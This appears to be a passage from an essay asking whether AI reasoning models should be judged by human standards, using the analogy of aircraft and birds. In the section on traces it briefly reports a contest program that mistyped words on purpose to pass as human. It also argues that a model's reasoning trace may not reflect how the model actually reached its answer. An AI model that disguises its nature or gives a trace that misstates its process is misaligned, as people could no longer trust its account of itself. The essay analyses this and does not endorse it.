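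The Wrights' aircraft differed from the stone because its pilot could steer it and so correct for a gust of wind. Whitby notes that the brothers, unlike most of their rivals, fully understood that they needed to control an aircraft as well as get it into the air. The standard for flight therefore has to include how a machine copes when conditions change, but it still doesn't have to mention birds. The teacher's changes to the bat-and-ball prices test whether a pupil can cope with change, as a gust tests a pilot. Ada's memorised "five cents" is right only if the prices stay the same, just as the stone stays on target only if nothing changes after the launch.

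### Is there a standard for reasoning that leaves people out?

The third premise is clearly true in mathematics. An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. This definition doesn't refer to people, so a computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Validity is a much less useful standard elsewhere. "The ball costs five cents or the moon is made of cheese" follows from "the ball costs five cents", but someone who kept drawing such conclusions would be a poor reasoner. Most everyday conclusions also go beyond what their premises guarantee. A doctor who infers an illness from three symptoms may be reasoning well even though the same symptoms sometimes have another cause.

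Truth can serve as the standard for some of these judgements. Forecasters, for example, often use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose someone forecasts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Someone who said 50% every day would score 0.25. The scores depend only on the forecasts and the weather, so it makes no difference whether either forecaster was human. Comparing forecasters this way takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of a judgement. A patient may die in an operation that 99% of patients survive, even if the surgeon was right to recommend it.

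In advice and explanation, it is hard to leave people out of the standard:

| Task | What would count as success | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Valid steps from the axioms to the theorem | Nowhere |
| Forecasting rain | A low average error over many days | Nowhere |
| Advising someone whether to change jobs | Advice that serves what that person values | As the client |
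| Explaining a proof to a student | The student understands it | As the audience |
| Deciding whether "you may have cake or fruit" lets a guest choose cake | Agreement with what speakers and listeners mean | As the standard itself |

The third premise is therefore false for some of these tasks. But the argument still works with a weaker premise, that the standard doesn't require the solver to *work* the way people do. An airliner's seats have to fit human bodies, but the airliner doesn't need to have a body itself. Good career advice depends on what the client values, but the adviser could work that out by a method people don't use. Even the question about cake and fruit requires only that the solver give the answer people would give.

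Even the weaker premise does not hold for the task of explaining how an answer was reached. A solver's explanation has to match the process that produced the answer. That process need not be human, but success at this task depends on the process as well as the result.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) proposes asking whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" instead of "human-like". This usefully separates how well a model performs from how it works, but it still measures models against people. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) argues that the comparison with aircraft fails because aeronautical engineers aren't trying to achieve bird-level flight, while many AI researchers are trying to match or exceed human intelligence. If engineers wanted a machine that could fly through a dense forest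 and settle gently on a branch, they would do well to study how birds do it.

Zador and colleagues also point out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that AI has borrowed from biology too. For example, research on the visual system of cats inspired an important type of neural network, and research on animal behaviour inspired reinforcement learning. Their reply doesn't refute the argument, because biology can be a good source of ideas without being necessary for success. But it is a reason not to conclude from the comparison that AI researchers can ignore how people think.

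### One theory for both wings

McKay writes that a jumbo jet and a sparrow have almost nothing in common. In fact, the same equation describes the lift on the wings of an airliner and on those of a gliding bird:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift has to equal weight, so the speed a flyer needs depends on how much weight each square metre of wing carries. A gull with a mass of 1 kilogram and 0.2 square metres of wing carries 5 kilograms per square metre. An airliner with a mass of 350,000 kilograms and 500 square metres of wing carries 700, which is 140 times as much. With the same air density and lift coefficient, the airliner has to fly √140, or about 12, times as fast.

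The comparison is persuasive largely because of this shared theory. We can say that an aircraft really flies, despite its rigid wings, because we know what it has in common with a bird. Nobody has a comparable equation for reasoning, and Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory". Hayes and Ford suggested that computer science could do for reasoning what aerodynamics does for flight, and in some cases it does. For example, a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, whether a person or a model solves it. But computer science doesn't predict that most people will turn over the wrong cards in Wason's task, or that a model will miscount coffee mugs.

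The order of events also differs. Whitby attributes working aircraft to a better understanding of aerodynamics, but developers built reasoning models without an agreed theory of why they work. That may not matter in the long run, since Hayes and Ford note that aerodynamics advanced quickly only once researchers had machines to experiment on. For now, nobody can tell from a model's design whether it is more like an aircraft or a catapult, so researchers have to test it on one kind of problem at a time.

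Aircraft helped biologists understand how birds soar. According to Whitby, many biologists in the 1920s believed that soaring birds rose because the sun heated the air in their hollow bones. In 1928 a glider pilot climbed in a column of rising warm air, which showed that the rising air alone was enough. Models might similarly help us understand human reasoning by showing what a task doesn't require. But a model's success doesn't show that people use its method. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes this point by asking whether birds must run on jet fuel, since we know how to build jets but not birds. Biologists could learn from the glider because it flew in the same air as birds, but its flight didn't show them how a bird's body works.

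### Learning from people's records

Language models start by learning to predict human writing, whereas no engineer has built an aircraft by training a machine to reproduce recordings of birds in flight. Kempt and Lavie describe reasoning models as learning to imitate people who think out loud and then improving on what they have learned. Models may therefore have more in common with people than aircraft have with birds.

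Language models complicate the lesson that Hayes, Ford and Whitby drew from aviation. Whitby thought it quite probable that no machine would ever fully pass Turing's test, just as no aircraft passes for a bird. Yet GPT-4.5 usually passed for the human when instructed to adopt a persona. Imitating people was a productive way to start. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, came later and is closer to the practical goals that Hayes and Ford recommended.

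But models imitate text, which records only part of what people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on the role of the body and social life in human reasoning, and notes that text-based models learn only from the "linguistic traces" of these practices. It gives this as a reason to doubt that models reason in a human way. The doubt is reasonable, but the argument isn't conclusive, because a system could learn a method from its written record, as a child can learn long division from a textbook.

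Anyone can see that an aircraft's wings don't flap, but researchers have to test whether a model uses human means, and the answer can differ from one task to the next. Experiments have found both outcomes. Haiku learned people's description of carrying but not their method, while Gemma's errors on everyday problems closely resembled people's. The comparison assumes that models don't use human means, so it can't help settle the question. Sébastien Bubeck doesn't need the comparison, because he believes that OpenAI's model reasons like a human.

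### A picture of flapping wings

An aircraft doesn't describe how it flies. If an airliner had a cabin screen that showed its wings beating up and down, passengers who knew nothing about engineering might believe the picture, especially if they always arrived safely. Their safe arrival would be evidence that the airliner flies well, but it wouldn't be evidence that its wings flap.

A reasoning trace can mislead in a similar way, because it reads as an account of how the model got its answer. The comparison with aircraft doesn't help us decide whether that account is true. But anyone who uses it to argue that a model succeeds by inhuman means has reason to be wary of a trace in which the model appears to think like a person.

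Aircraft have instruments that report on the flight, such as altimeters. Engineers design an altimeter so that its reading depends on air pressure, which falls with height, and they check it against known values. Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't create a similar link between the words of its trace and the process that produces its answers.

Some of the human style in traces may be like Hayes and Ford's beak and feathers, which would make an aircraft look more like a bird without helping it fly. They describe a program that won a Turing test competition and sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. DeepSeek's researchers gave R1 its conversational style to please users, not to deceive anyone. But the debate-like style that Kim and colleagues studied seems to help models get answers right, so the beak comparison probably doesn't fit everything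 human-looking in a trace. The written steps can also help produce the answer, whereas the screen in the cabin plays no part in keeping the airliner in the air.

### Landing on a branch

Hayes and Ford observed that aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound but will probably never land on a tree branch or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean. If models and people reach their answers by different means, we should likewise expect models to be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others that people find easy. Models that help prove famous theorems but miscount coffee mugs fit this expectation well. Their successes can therefore be real even though they fail on some easy questions.

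Uneven performance causes less trouble in aviation, partly because nobody needs an airliner to do everything a bird can, such as land on a branch. Hayes and Ford similarly argued that few people would call other machines brittle for working only on their intended tasks, though critics made that complaint about the specialised AI programs of the time. This defence is weaker for reasoning models because companies offer them for almost any question.

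McKay answers that early aircraft stalled in gusts that birds handled easily, and that engineers gradually made aircraft more robust. Models have improved quickly too, and may continue to. But engineers could explain why a wing stalls. It loses lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle. This limits the lift coefficient, so the lift equation gives a minimum speed for level flight, which a pilot can know before takeoff.

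*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) raises the same concern about AI, asking how people can ensure that a system is predictable if it doesn't think as they do. It recommends human-like understanding where that is useful, for instance where people have to interpret a system or work with it, and other designs where it isn't. An airliner is predictable even though it doesn't fly like a bird, because its limits are in the flight manual, but nobody can yet write an equivalent manual for a reasoning model.
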